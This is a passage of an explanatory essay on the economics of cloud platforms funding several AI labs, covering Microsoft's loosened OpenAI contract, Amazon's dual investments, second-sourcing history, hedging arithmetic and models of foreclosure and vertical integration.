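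Nadella replied that a model company might suffer a "winner's curse", doing the hard and expensive work of inventing something only to be "one copy away from that being commoditized". The profit would go to whoever owns the data and the surrounding software, because they can adapt any good model. He also said that if a lab charged too much, a company building products on its model would replace that model. As long as several models compete and an open one limits prices, "there is enough room here to go build value on top of models."

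Nadella also described how Microsoft could lose. If everyone used one model and it learned continuously from all that use, he said, "that's game set match and you shut shop." He thought this unlikely because customers use different models for different jobs, as they do with databases. But he conceded that the argument about who would profit "can be made both ways."

Nadella publicly warned about the same outcome in an essay posted on X on June 14, 2026, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". He objected to companies "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see." According to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*, he argued that each company should keep its own data, tests and accumulated know-how in a system it controls, so that it can change models without losing what it has learned. He added that a future in which a few models take all the value would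 not be tolerated politically. A week later, he made the same case to the Wall Street Journal, according to Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*.

Critics quickly noticed that Microsoft would benefit. Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, pointed out that the company already sells the things that would surround a replaceable model, such as permissions, security and data storage. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, called one of the essay's main claims "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future." Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) read the essay as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic from someone who feared they would take Microsoft's business too.

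Ojha thought Nadella's advice was probably right, even though it was self-interested. That self-interest also helps show what Microsoft wants, because Nadella's public argument matches what the theory of complements predicts a company like Microsoft would want. But it is still a public argument, and Microsoft's products follow it unevenly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, also from June, Nadella confirmed that customers could get Microsoft's deepest form of customisation only with its own MAI models. An insurer that took up the offer would find it harder to switch to another lab.

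A reader replied to Ojha that if customers can swap one model for another, they may also be able to swap Microsoft's software for somebody else's. The profit then goes to whichever layer becomes interchangeable last, and nobody yet knows which that will be.

### Do the clouds have market power?

Cheaper models raise a cloud company's profit only if it can keep its own price above cost. The cloud in the example can do this because it is the only one. If several clouds competed and one lab had no close rival, the lab would charge 50 and the clouds would earn nothing from computing, as in the last row of the table. If both the clouds and the labs faced competition, the price would fall to zero and buyers would get the whole benefit.

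In 2026, sellers of computing could charge high prices. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic, which attributed the change mostly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The short-term computing made up about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure that quarter, and Anthropic said it cost significantly more than similar computing under its multi-year contracts.

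High prices in a shortage don't prove that any one cloud company has market power, since a hundred small sellers would also charge more if buyers wanted more machines than existed. But a shortage changes how a cloud gains from cheap models. Suppose the cloud in the example has machines for only 30 units. Buyers will pay 70 for each, however the cloud and the lab divide the money. With one lab and an even split, the cloud gets 35 × 30, or 1,050. With competing labs, it gets the full 70 × 30, or 2,100. In both cases, it sells the same amount of computing and buyers pay the same price.

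Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was short of capacity and was declining to sell raw GPU time to a number of new labs, though he wished it could take on more of them. Microsoft kept machines for its established business customers, its own products and its own research. This was sensible, but a company determined to have many labs would have given some of them computing at its own expense.

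Chip designers can also benefit from competition among labs. If Nvidia is a third monopolist, Cournot's formula gives a price of 25 for each of the three sellers, and the cloud earns 625. Competition among labs would raise that to 1,111, and Nvidia would gain just as much. Similarly, if Amazon, Microsoft or Google pays to support another lab and models get cheaper as a result, the other two can benefit without having paid anything.

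### Are models interchangeable?

If models were true commodities, their makers would earn little more than the cost of running them. Anthropic earns far more than that. In the November 2025 interview, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running its models for customers, had risen that year from well below 40% to above 60%. It rose while OpenAI, Google and xAI were all competitive and Chinese developers were releasing more open models. Nadella didn't dispute the figures.

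Margins can rise in a competitive market if costs fall faster than prices. They can also rise if customers find one lab's model better for work they value highly, such as programming. Dwarkesh Patel said that models at the time cost anywhere from cents to dollars per million tokens. Buyers who pay dollars evidently don't consider the models interchangeable.

Anthropic's prospectus provides firmer figures. Only about $15 of the insurer's $100 went on answering requests, which implies a gross margin of about 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presumably refers to this margin. It may not count the same costs as Dylan Patel's figures, and it leaves out the fees that cloud companies keep on sales of Claude. Subtracting just the $2.7 billion increase in those fees lowers the margin to 69%. Even so, competition had not forced Claude's price close to the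 cost of serving it.

Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) used data on computing to estimate a gross margin of only 44% for the second quarter. Estimates differ this much partly because a lab uses the same kind of machines to serve customers and to do research, and outsiders have to guess how it divides the cost between the two.

Comparing revenue with total spending on computing avoids that guess. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in about 69 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra puts the third quarter at $1.72, with the fall coming mostly from the expensive short-term contracts. The ratio isn't a gross margin, but its direction shows that Anthropic's position against its suppliers improved for half a year and then worsened. Throughout, its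 customers kept paying well above the cost of serving them.

There is some sign that customers do switch. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports this slowdown, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links it to a period when several Claude models disappointed users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Seasonal demand and Anthropic's rules on keeping customer data may have contributed too. But 47% growth in three months doesn't suggest a mass departure, and Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

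Customers may also save money by using a weaker model where it is good enough. Nadella told Stratechery that for one task at the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes, a model with 5 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) did as well as one with 500 billion. Microsoft trains software to choose a model for each request, and Nadella usually lets it choose. If more buyers do the same, routine work could become a commodity while difficult work stays expensive. Stratechery's Ben Thompson doubted that models are always so easy to swap, because a model and the software that gives it tools increasingly work as one product. Nadella said Microsoft's Cowork assistant could use any lab's models, but Thompson found that Microsoft's documentation still listed only Anthropic's.

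### Who would pay for research?

In the example, the cloud earns money only when customers use a model, but real labs also buy computing to develop the next one. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. (The $9.7 billion given earlier for research must therefore include other costs, such as salaries.) Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, so at least $6.5 billion of the computing went to something else, presumably mostly research. The theory of complements therefore leaves out nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's spending on computing.

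A lab that sold its model at the cost of serving it would have no revenue left for research, so it would have to fund research from investors or buy less computing. A cloud company that succeeded in commoditising models could therefore lose some of its largest computing orders.

OpenAI shows how large the effect can be. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and investors covered the difference. Close to half of those costs, around $17 billion, went to Microsoft, which therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from its customers. In such a year, a cloud company gains more from a well-funded lab than from one with low prices.

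Contracts that can't be cancelled protect the cloud companies if model prices fall, unless the lab runs out of cash and can't pay. By Tully's calculation, such contracts make up 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure agreements listed in Anthropic's October prospectus.

### Labs that sell what the platforms sell

The theory also assumes that each firm stays in its own layer, but some labs sell coding tools that compete with Microsoft's. At the end of 2024, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot brought in nearly all the revenue from AI coding agents, about $500 million a year, by Dylan Patel's estimate. A year later, the market was worth $5 billion to $6 billion a year and Copilot's share was below 25%. Two of its main rivals were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

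Nadella answered that a smaller share of a much larger market can still be worth more, and Copilot's revenue had roughly doubled. He also pointed out that developers using the rival agents store their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The labs had therefore become complements to GitHub even as they competed with Copilot.

The same could happen in computing. Nadella told Stratechery that OpenAI and Anthropic would eventually build their own infrastructure, though they might also keep using other companies' clouds. Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centres that other firms operate, instead of renting the centres fully equipped. According to Tully, chips and other equipment account for about 80% of a data centre's cost, so buying them is expensive. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, but its cash reserves would let it spend far more.

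## Avoiding dependence on one lab: bargaining power and hedging

Working with several labs can give a cloud company bargaining power and reduce its risk, as well as providing cheap models. If it depends on one lab, that lab can demand a larger share of what the two earn together. If that lab falls behind its rivals, the cloud company may end up with data centres and products that few customers want.

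The first danger is what economists call hold-up, in which one party uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms. Suppose Microsoft spends $1 billion fitting OpenAI's models into Word and Excel. It can walk away from a bad deal before it spends the money. Afterwards, much of that work is worthless without OpenAI, so Microsoft would lose less by accepting a higher price than by refusing it. A contract helps, but nobody can specify in advance what a model will do in five years or what it should cost. The lab runs a similar risk when it tunes its models to one company's chips.

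### IBM, Intel and AMD

Computer makers also faced the problem of depending on one supplier for processors. They responded by using second sources, alternative suppliers that stop any single supplier from dictating terms. The company that designed a chip would license another company to make and sell it in return for a royalty. Werdegar (1994) explains in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp*, a California Supreme Court ruling, that computer makers often preferred chips with more than one source because this helped ensure competition and a reliable supply.

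IBM wanted to avoid depending on one supplier when it chose the processor for its first personal computer. Motorola's 68000 was the logical choice on performance, according to EEJournal, but Motorola was only beginning to send out samples. IBM wanted a cheap processor that was already in full production and had a second source. It chose Intel's and required Intel to license AMD and others to make the chip, according to Bates White, a consultancy that worked on AMD's side in a later dispute.

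Intel agreed partly because it hoped to make the basic design of its 8086 chip the market standard, which would guarantee sales of later chips. AMD had to give up a partnership with another chip maker, Zilog, so it wanted a long commitment in return. Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement in February 1982.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) explains why a monopolist might invite a competitor in. Suppose a computer maker must spend 30 redesigning its machine around a new chip, which will then be worth 100 to it. Once it has spent the 30, a sole supplier can charge the full 100, leaving the computer maker with a loss of 30. Expecting this, the computer maker doesn't buy, and the chip company earns nothing. The chip company can't credibly promise a low price, because it will want to break the promise later. But if it licenses a rival whose competition will hold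 the price to 60, the computer maker gains 10 by buying, and the chip company earns money from sales and royalties.

The result depends on a large setup cost. Farrell and Gallini found that when the cost is small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without any commitment.

Intel's later conduct shows how such a commitment can fail. From mid-1984 Intel wanted to be the only maker of its next major chip, the 386, but hid this from AMD and customers because it feared the news could limit the chip's market. An internal note from 1985 said Intel didn't need a second source for the 386, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one." AMD eventually reverse-engineered the chip, but had no copy to sell until March 1991. An arbitrator found that Intel had acted in bad faith and gave AMD a permanent, royalty-free licence to the Intel technology in its copy. He refused AMD the hundreds of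 millions of dollars it wanted for lost profits, partly because it had been slow to look for another way into the market.

AI models are less interchangeable than those chips were. AMD's 8086 ran the same software as Intel's, but an insurer that moves from Claude to GPT has to redo its tests and instructions. Microsoft's right to run and adapt OpenAI's models itself is the nearest thing in AI to a licensed second source. That protects Microsoft if OpenAI raises its price, but Microsoft still relies on OpenAI to develop the next model.

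The argument about setup costs also helps explain why Amazon offers several labs' models in Bedrock. An insurer considering Bedrock can see that if one lab raises its price in two years, another lab's model will be available on the same Amazon bill. Having a choice of labs does not protect the insurer if Amazon raises the price of computing.

### How an alternative changes the split

Suppose a cloud company and a lab can earn 100 together and nothing apart. If they bargain equally well, each gets 50.

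Now the cloud company finds a second lab, and working with that lab would be worth 40 to it. It won't accept less than 40 from the original partnership, which leaves 60 to split evenly. The cloud company gets 40 + 30, or 70, and the first lab gets 30. If the first lab also finds another cloud company worth 40 to it, only 20 remains to split, and each side gets 40 + 10, or 50, as before.

| Who has an alternative worth 40 | Cloud company gets | Lab gets |
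|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| The cloud company only | 70 | 30 |
| The lab only | 30 | 70 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The cloud company's share rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar it could earn without the deal, and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar the lab could earn without it. A lab that buys from or sells through several platforms at once (multi-homing) can therefore cancel what the cloud company gained by working with several labs.

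Alternative partners also cost money to keep. If each side pays 15 to maintain one, both end up with 35 instead of 50. Neither can stop without losing more, because a cloud company that dropped its second lab would get only 30. Both would be better off if neither had looked for another partner, but each gains by looking for one, whatever the other does.

The calculation assumes that the cloud company can collect its 40 while it negotiates with the first lab. If it had to end the partnership permanently to get the 40, the threat would not be credible, because even an equal split would give it more. Microsoft is closer to the first situation because it can sell Claude during a dispute with OpenAI, and customers who don't want to wait can switch models.

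A firm's alternative can also be something it makes itself. *Strategic bi-sourcing* (Beladi and Mukherjee, 2008) showed that a manufacturer can profit from making some of a component in-house, even when an outside supplier makes it more cheaply, because doing so pushes down the supplier's price. Microsoft's own MAI models could serve this purpose even if they didn't match OpenAI's best. If they were worth 20 to Microsoft as a fallback, and OpenAI had no alternative, Microsoft's share in the example would rise from 50 to 60.

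### Microsoft and OpenAI loosen their contract

Amazon was the first cloud provider to work with OpenAI, then a small research lab, according to *How Amazon got OpenAI back* (Heath, 2026). Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. According to Quartz's trial coverage, Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft also gave OpenAI cheap computing early on and expected promotional benefits in exchange. Businesses that wanted to build on OpenAI's models had to get them from OpenAI or Azure.

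In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella emailed colleagues that he wanted to avoid a repeat of the early PC business, with Microsoft in IBM's place and OpenAI in Microsoft's. IBM had protected itself against dependence on Intel but not on Microsoft, which also sold the PC's operating system to IBM's competitors. GeekWire reported the email after a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, produced it in court in May 2026.

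On the witness stand, Nadella called Microsoft's investment in OpenAI a "one-way door". Microsoft had to take computing power away from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI. Vocolife's *Nadella's OpenAI Fear*, a summary of GeekWire's report, quotes him as saying Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI."

The email is strong evidence because Nadella wrote it for colleagues, years before the trial. But it shows that he feared dependence, not that he wanted several labs. Microsoft's remedy at the time was to secure rights to OpenAI's technology. It later invested the $10 billion, and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* reports that Microsoft had projected a return of $92 billion, so it also expected to profit from depending on OpenAI.

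Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and Nadella described the new terms to Dwarkesh Patel that November. OpenAI could run ChatGPT on any cloud, but its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, had to stay on Azure. Custom models that OpenAI built with companies such as Salesforce also had to run on Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models and chip designs, but it had given up its right of first refusal, which had given it first claim on OpenAI's orders for computing.

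By then, OpenAI was already working with Amazon. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told Heath in late April 2026 that the companies' partnership had been under way for six to nine months, which would mean it began between late July and late October 2025.

Microsoft (2026) announced another set of terms on April 27. The changes went in both directions.

A news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, adds that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stay at 20% of its revenue.

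| Term | Before April 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure, with a few exceptions | Any cloud, though new products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, tied to OpenAI's technical progress | 20% through 2030 whatever the progress, up to an undisclosed cap |
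| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. The amendment therefore partly permitted something that had already begun. The outcome fits the case in which both sides have alternatives, since OpenAI had Amazon's $50 billion offer and Microsoft had Claude. OpenAI won the freedom to sell anywhere and a cap on what it owes, while Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI and made its own income more certain. Outsiders don't know the size of the cap, so they can't tell who did better.

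The next day, AWS began offering OpenAI's models. Garman wouldn't give the financial terms but said they include a revenue share (Oreskovic, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon*). Garman also told Heath that Amazon would be a better partner to OpenAI, evidently meaning better than Microsoft had been.

### Microsoft adds Claude, then its own models

Microsoft had started paying for a second lab's models before the contract changed, apparently to improve the quality of its Copilot assistant. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying for Anthropic's models to improve it. *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026), summarising an account by The Information, quotes him as saying, "At the time,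 that was heresy." By October 2026, Copilot was sending each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

Microsoft turned to Anthropic when relying on OpenAI began to hurt one of its main products. Better bargaining terms may have been a welcome side effect. That the move was considered heresy suggests Microsoft had been far from wanting several labs for their own sake.

According to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft moved some features of its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own MAI models in July 2026. Beladi and Mukherjee's theory would predict this, though Microsoft would also do it if its own models were cheaper to run.

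Microsoft still depended on OpenAI for about 70% of its AI revenue in August 2026, according to an analysis of company filings reported by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Adding Claude to Copilot makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI as a supplier, but not as a customer that rents enormous amounts of computing. Microsoft can reduce that dependence only by finding other customers to rent its computing.

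### Garman's case for funding both labs

Garman defended Amazon's investments at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026. He said AWS has always worked with companies it competes against because it could never build every service itself. According to Digital Today, he added that AWS follows a principle of "not giving ourselves an unfair advantage" over partners. Shopifreaks' *AWS CEO says investing billions in both Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that he cited Oracle as a precedent, because it sells its databases on AWS while competing with it.

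Garman's commercial reason is more persuasive than the comparison with Oracle, which explains why Amazon sells rivals' products but not why it would pay $50 billion for a share in one. He told Heath that the partnership's main aim was to get OpenAI's technology to AWS customers. Microsoft's cloud already offered both labs' models, so AWS risked losing any customer who wanted GPT.

That gives Amazon a reason to want access to the two leading labs, even if it doesn't care how many labs exist. Amazon is also responding to Microsoft, and would have had less to fear from offering only Claude if neither cloud had sold both labs' models.

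Garman didn't say that OpenAI gives Amazon more leverage over Anthropic, but he would have had little reason to say so in public. The leverage may be small anyway, because Anthropic has alternatives to Amazon. It sells Claude on all three big clouds and trains on three companies' chips.

Like Jassy, Garman expects customers to use several models, with routing software picking one for each step of a job. If customers let the software choose, AWS could move work away from a lab that raised its price, and customers wouldn't have to change anything. That would give AWS much more bargaining power than a long list of models that customers rarely switch between.

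### Backing more than one possible leader

A cloud company has to build data centres before it knows which lab will lead. Even if it never bargained with its labs, it might want to back several of them as a hedge, so that it is ready for more than one outcome.

Suppose a set of data centres will earn 100 if the leading lab rents them and 20 otherwise. A cloud company backs one lab, which has a 40% chance of leading. On average it earns

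0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52.

It then backs a second lab with a 30% chance. Only one lab can lead, so the chance that one of its partners does is now 70%:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

Backing the second lab is worth up to 24. Backing a third lab with a 10% chance would add only 8, so a cloud company has good reason to support two or three strong labs but much less reason to support many weak ones.

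The gain from a second lab also depends on how much the data centres would earn without the leading lab. In a shortage, almost anyone will rent them. If they earned 80 without the leading lab, the averages would be 88 with one partner and 94 with two, so the second lab would add only 6. AWS was short of capacity in 2026, so hedging can't have been worth much to it that year. Hedging matters more for buildings and power supplies that will outlast the shortage.

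Both calculations assume that either lab could use the same data centres. Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that if Microsoft built for one model design, it would be "one tweak away" from wasting the money. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only some parts of the model. A change like that can alter how much data the chips must exchange, and so how engineers should wire them together.

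A general-purpose data centre may be less efficient for any single lab, but the benefit of hedging can outweigh a large loss of efficiency. In the example, a shared site that earned only 80 from the leading lab, instead of 100, would still average 62 with two partners, compared with 52 for the specialised site with one.

Nadella applied the same reasoning to chips and locations. New Nvidia chips need different power and cooling, so he didn't want to build too much for one generation. European rules on where data can be stored also limit how much work Microsoft can send to a site in Texas. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft gave up some data centre sites it had planned to lease. Nadella said he didn't want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company", and he expected that any lab that grew large enough would eventually run its own infrastructure.

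Garman described a different kind of protection in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Amazon buys land and power three to five years ahead, when it knows least about demand, but it can resell them. Garman called them "two-way-door investments", unlike Nadella's investment in OpenAI, which was a one-way door. Amazon orders servers only a few months ahead, and customers often commit to using them for three to five years. These long contracts protect Amazon less if the customer is a lab that might run out of money.

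### Finding customers for Trainium and TPUs

Amazon and Google have another use for outside labs, because both design AI chips and need someone to run large workloads on them. Using their own chips instead of Nvidia's can save a lot of money. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that equipment that loses its value within five or six years makes up 75% of a data centre's total cost, and that Nvidia's margin on that equipment is 75%. On those figures, about 56 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre goes to Nvidia's margin, though the true share is lower where other companies supply some of the equipment.

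Chips are expensive to design. A $4 billion design would add $4,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of one million, but only $1,000 in a run of four million. A big lab can provide enough demand for the larger run. It also finds faults and improves the software, which makes the chip easier to sell to smaller customers.

Most customers have little reason to be the first to adopt a new chip. Nadella said that a new chip's biggest competitor may be Nvidia's previous generation, which already runs every model. A company with its own chip must therefore create or subsidise demand for it. Microsoft plans to design its Maia chips and MAI models together. Google can run Gemini on its TPUs, but Amazon's own Nova models are less prominent, so Amazon probably needs demand from outside labs more.

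Dylan Patel estimated in the same interview that Google would make five to seven million TPUs and Amazon three to five million of its own chips, with Microsoft far behind. Amazon's agreement with OpenAI includes a major commitment to use Trainium, according to FOMO Daily. With a second large customer, Trainium depends less on Anthropic's plans.

This gives Amazon, unlike a pure investor, a reason to finance labs beyond the return on its shares. If a $5 billion investment led a lab to use Trainium instead of Nvidia's chips for some of its work, Amazon might recover part of the money through lower chip costs even if the shares never rose.

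Tying labs to a platform's own chips also makes the labs harder to replace. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out that a technical dependence remains even if companies renegotiate their contract. A lab that has tuned its models to Trainium can't leave quickly, and Amazon can't easily find another customer for a chip tailored to that lab's needs. Using chips this way therefore works against the flexibility that Nadella wanted from his data centres.

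### What it costs to keep several labs

Rival labs pay to solve many of the same problems. Nadella didn't want Microsoft's researchers to repeat work that OpenAI had already done, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's results. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic can't avoid this duplication, and helps to pay for two large training programmes that overlap. Some of the duplication brings in income for a cloud company, since each lab rents machines for its own experiments. It becomes a cost when a lab pays the rent with the cloud company's own investment, or when the company could have rented the machines to another customer.

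Turning down business to stay flexible is expensive too. Before Microsoft's pause, Dylan Patel's firm expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. By November 2025, the forecast had fallen to about 9.5. The firm expected Oracle, which took some of the sites and much of the work, to grow from a fifth of Microsoft's size to larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027. Oracle's gross margin on that work was about 35%, lower than Microsoft was used to, but still profit that Microsoft chose to forgo.

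Partners may also become less willing to trust a company that works with their rivals. A lab that tunes its models to Trainium presumably has to tell Amazon's engineers a lot about how those models work, and Amazon also owns part of the lab's closest competitor. Outsiders can't easily check whether Amazon follows Garman's principle of fairness. Anthropic has warned its own investors about this kind of conflict, and Microsoft considered suing over OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

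*Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* models a buyer that keeps the option of switching to a new supplier. The option can lower the buyer's future costs, but it also reduces the existing supplier's expected profit, which affects that supplier's decisions from the start. A lab that expected Microsoft to replace it might charge more now, or spend less time adapting its models to Excel.

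Backing several labs also can't protect a cloud company from a fall in demand for AI as a whole. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a slump in which the data centres earn 20 whichever lab leads. Average earnings fall from 76 to 62 with two partners, and from 52 to 44 with one. Having two partners is still better on average, but it doesn't raise earnings in the slump. A company with two partners would also hold shares in two struggling labs, and perhaps have unpaid bills from both.

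## When a platform gains from fewer labs or weaker rivalry

Cheap models, bargaining power and hedging give a platform firm reasons to want several labs, but those reasons depend on the firm earning most of its AI money from computing. A firm with a strong model of its own, or a large stake in one lab, may gain more when other labs do badly.

### A platform that could win outright

In the earlier example with a single cloud, the cloud company earned 2,500 when equally good labs competed, and it would earn the same if it owned the only lab. Its control of computing already lets it collect the full monopoly profit from customers, so a monopoly in models would not increase its earnings.

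That changes when clouds compete with each other. The price of computing falls to cost, and a firm that owns the only good model earns the whole 2,500 from it. If there are also several good models, no firm makes a profit. A firm that is strong in models and weaker in the cloud should therefore want fewer rival labs, while a firm with the opposite strengths should want more.

Google comes closest to wanting fewer labs, because it has a smaller cloud business than Amazon or Microsoft, owns Gemini outright and can put it in front of very many people. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, puts Google's share of web search at about 90%, of mobile operating systems at 72.5% and of browsers at 68%.

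If Gemini became the only model worth paying for, Google would earn the 2,500. If Claude did instead, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would bring it 335, plus whatever it made from renting machines to Anthropic. The stake looks more like insurance against losing than a sign that Google wants a strong competitor. Lichtenberg points out that Google sells Gemini to many of the business customers Anthropic is pursuing.

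Amazon's Nova models compete with Claude too, but Amazon has put $68 billion into two outside labs, which suggests it doesn't expect Nova to win. Microsoft's interest is less clear. It has its own MAI models, but it also owns about 23% of OpenAI and has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it would profit for some years if OpenAI won. After that it might face the dominant supplier that Nadella has feared since 2022.

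Google has contracted to sell Anthropic at least $121.3 billion of computing, which doesn't fit a simple plan to win alone. Refusing the sale would have hurt Claude only if Anthropic couldn't find enough computing elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX also sell computing to Anthropic, so Google might have lost the order and still had to compete with Claude.

A firm may also want a rival to survive without wanting it to be strong. Lichtenberg compares the non-voting stakes in Anthropic to Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Apple was too weak to threaten Windows. Keeping such a company alive costs a dominant firm little, and doing so doesn't show whether the firm would welcome several equal rivals.

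### Worse service at the same price

A platform firm can weaken its rivals by cutting off their supply or by supplying them badly. Economists call both foreclosure, and Besanson's model shows when supplying rivals badly is profitable.

In the model, one company supplies an AI model to app makers and sells an app of its own. It first sets a fee and decides how good a service each app gets. The app makers then decide whether to take part, how much to invest in their products and what to charge. Finally, customers choose an app based partly on the supplier's service and partly on the app maker's own work.

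Good service can mean fast replies, generous usage limits, room for longer documents or access to new features. The supplier can worsen any of these for a rival without changing the fee. Some of the rival's customers then move to the supplier's own app. But some rivals close or go to another supplier, and their fees go with them. The supplier gives its own app better service when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

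The left side measures the gain from taking customers, where α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the supplier's service, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the lost fees, where p is the fee, ρ is the chance that a rival takes part, η is how strongly that chance responds to better service, and q is the quality of service that rivals get. Discrimination is more attractive when the supplier earns high margins on its own app, and less attractive when fees are high or rivals can easily leave.

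The damage to a rival can grow over time. An app maker that gets slow service from its supplier gains fewer customers from each improvement to its product, so it invests less and falls further behind. A supplier may also start generously and worsen the service once rivals depend on it, a pattern that Besanson calls "open early, closed late." Suppose an app maker could earn 90 with another supplier, but switching would cost 30. Its present supplier can push its profit down to 60 before the app maker leaves.

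Besanson applied the model to four companies and estimated that Google had the largest gap between the service it would give its own products and the service it would give rivals, 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published inputs can't produce that figure. In the model, the service a company gives its own app is α × m × S × (1 − S), divided by a cost term that Besanson sets at 1. With Google's values, an α of 0.8 and an m of 0.4, the result is never above 0.08. Solving for the rivals' service gives about 0.19, which would mean that Google did better by favouring its rivals. The trade-off in the model is sound, but its ranking of companies is not usable evidence. Besanson stresses that the estimates are illustrative and that nobody has systematically measured these gaps.

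A cloud company that supplies a lab and sells its own models faces a similar trade-off. Suppose Amazon earns $30 from each customer who uses Claude on its cloud and $60 from each who uses Nova. If it let Claude's service get worse and ten customers left, it would lose $300, and it would break even if five of them chose Nova. Amazon's shares in Anthropic slightly increase the number who would have to choose Nova. If Anthropic made $20 on each customer, Amazon's 14.6% stake would cost it another $29, so six would have to choose Nova.

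Google could make the opposite decision with the same numbers, because more customers leaving Claude would probably choose Gemini than Nova.

Claude's availability on three clouds protects Anthropic here. If Bedrock became slow, the insurer could buy Claude through Google or Microsoft instead, and Amazon might lose the insurer's storage business as well. Besanson adds that software for routing requests among suppliers weakens the incentive to discriminate. The economic model has only one supplier, so it leaves out much of this protection. Anthropic's research is more exposed than its sales, because moving a large training run is far harder than sending a customer's question to another data centre.

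Outsiders could look for discrimination by sending identical requests through a supplier's own app and through the service it sells to others. Besanson suggests sending them at the same time of day, separating the results by region and price tier, and repeating the test for months. To test a cloud company, outsiders could compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude on the other two clouds. A brief slowdown would be weak evidence of discrimination, because a shortage of machines would look the same from outside.

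In early 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to stronger models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson lists several innocent explanations, including limited capacity and changes in what customers were asking the model to do, and concludes that the public data can't settle the matter.

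A company can also keep its best model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners while selling the weaker Opus 4.7 to everyone. Competition erodes this kind of advantage less easily than an advantage in service, because it lasts until the company releases the model or someone matches it. The restriction may be justified if the model is dangerous. To tell safety from self-interest, Besanson would ask whether the company has published its reasons, admitted competitors with a legitimate need and set conditions for wider release. Anthropic had done all three, and its partners included Google and Microsoft.

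### When joining two layers pays

A platform firm could avoid the conflict between supplier and customer by buying a lab or building all its products on one lab's models. In Xu and colleagues' model, such a merger is profitable if the deployer learns a lot from experience, and whether customers gain depends largely on the same condition.

In one numerical example, the deployer earns 5 for each unit of use and pays 2.5 in licence fees. The merged firm pays no fee, so it keeps twice as much from each unit and at first puts twice the effort into adapting the model, which gives customers a better product. If learning is strong enough, society as a whole gains too.

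When learning is weak, a merged firm and its customers can both end up worse off if the firm can't switch to a newcomer's model that is cheaper to adapt. The newcomer loses too, but the merging firms have no reason to count that loss, so a merger can be profitable for them and still bad overall.

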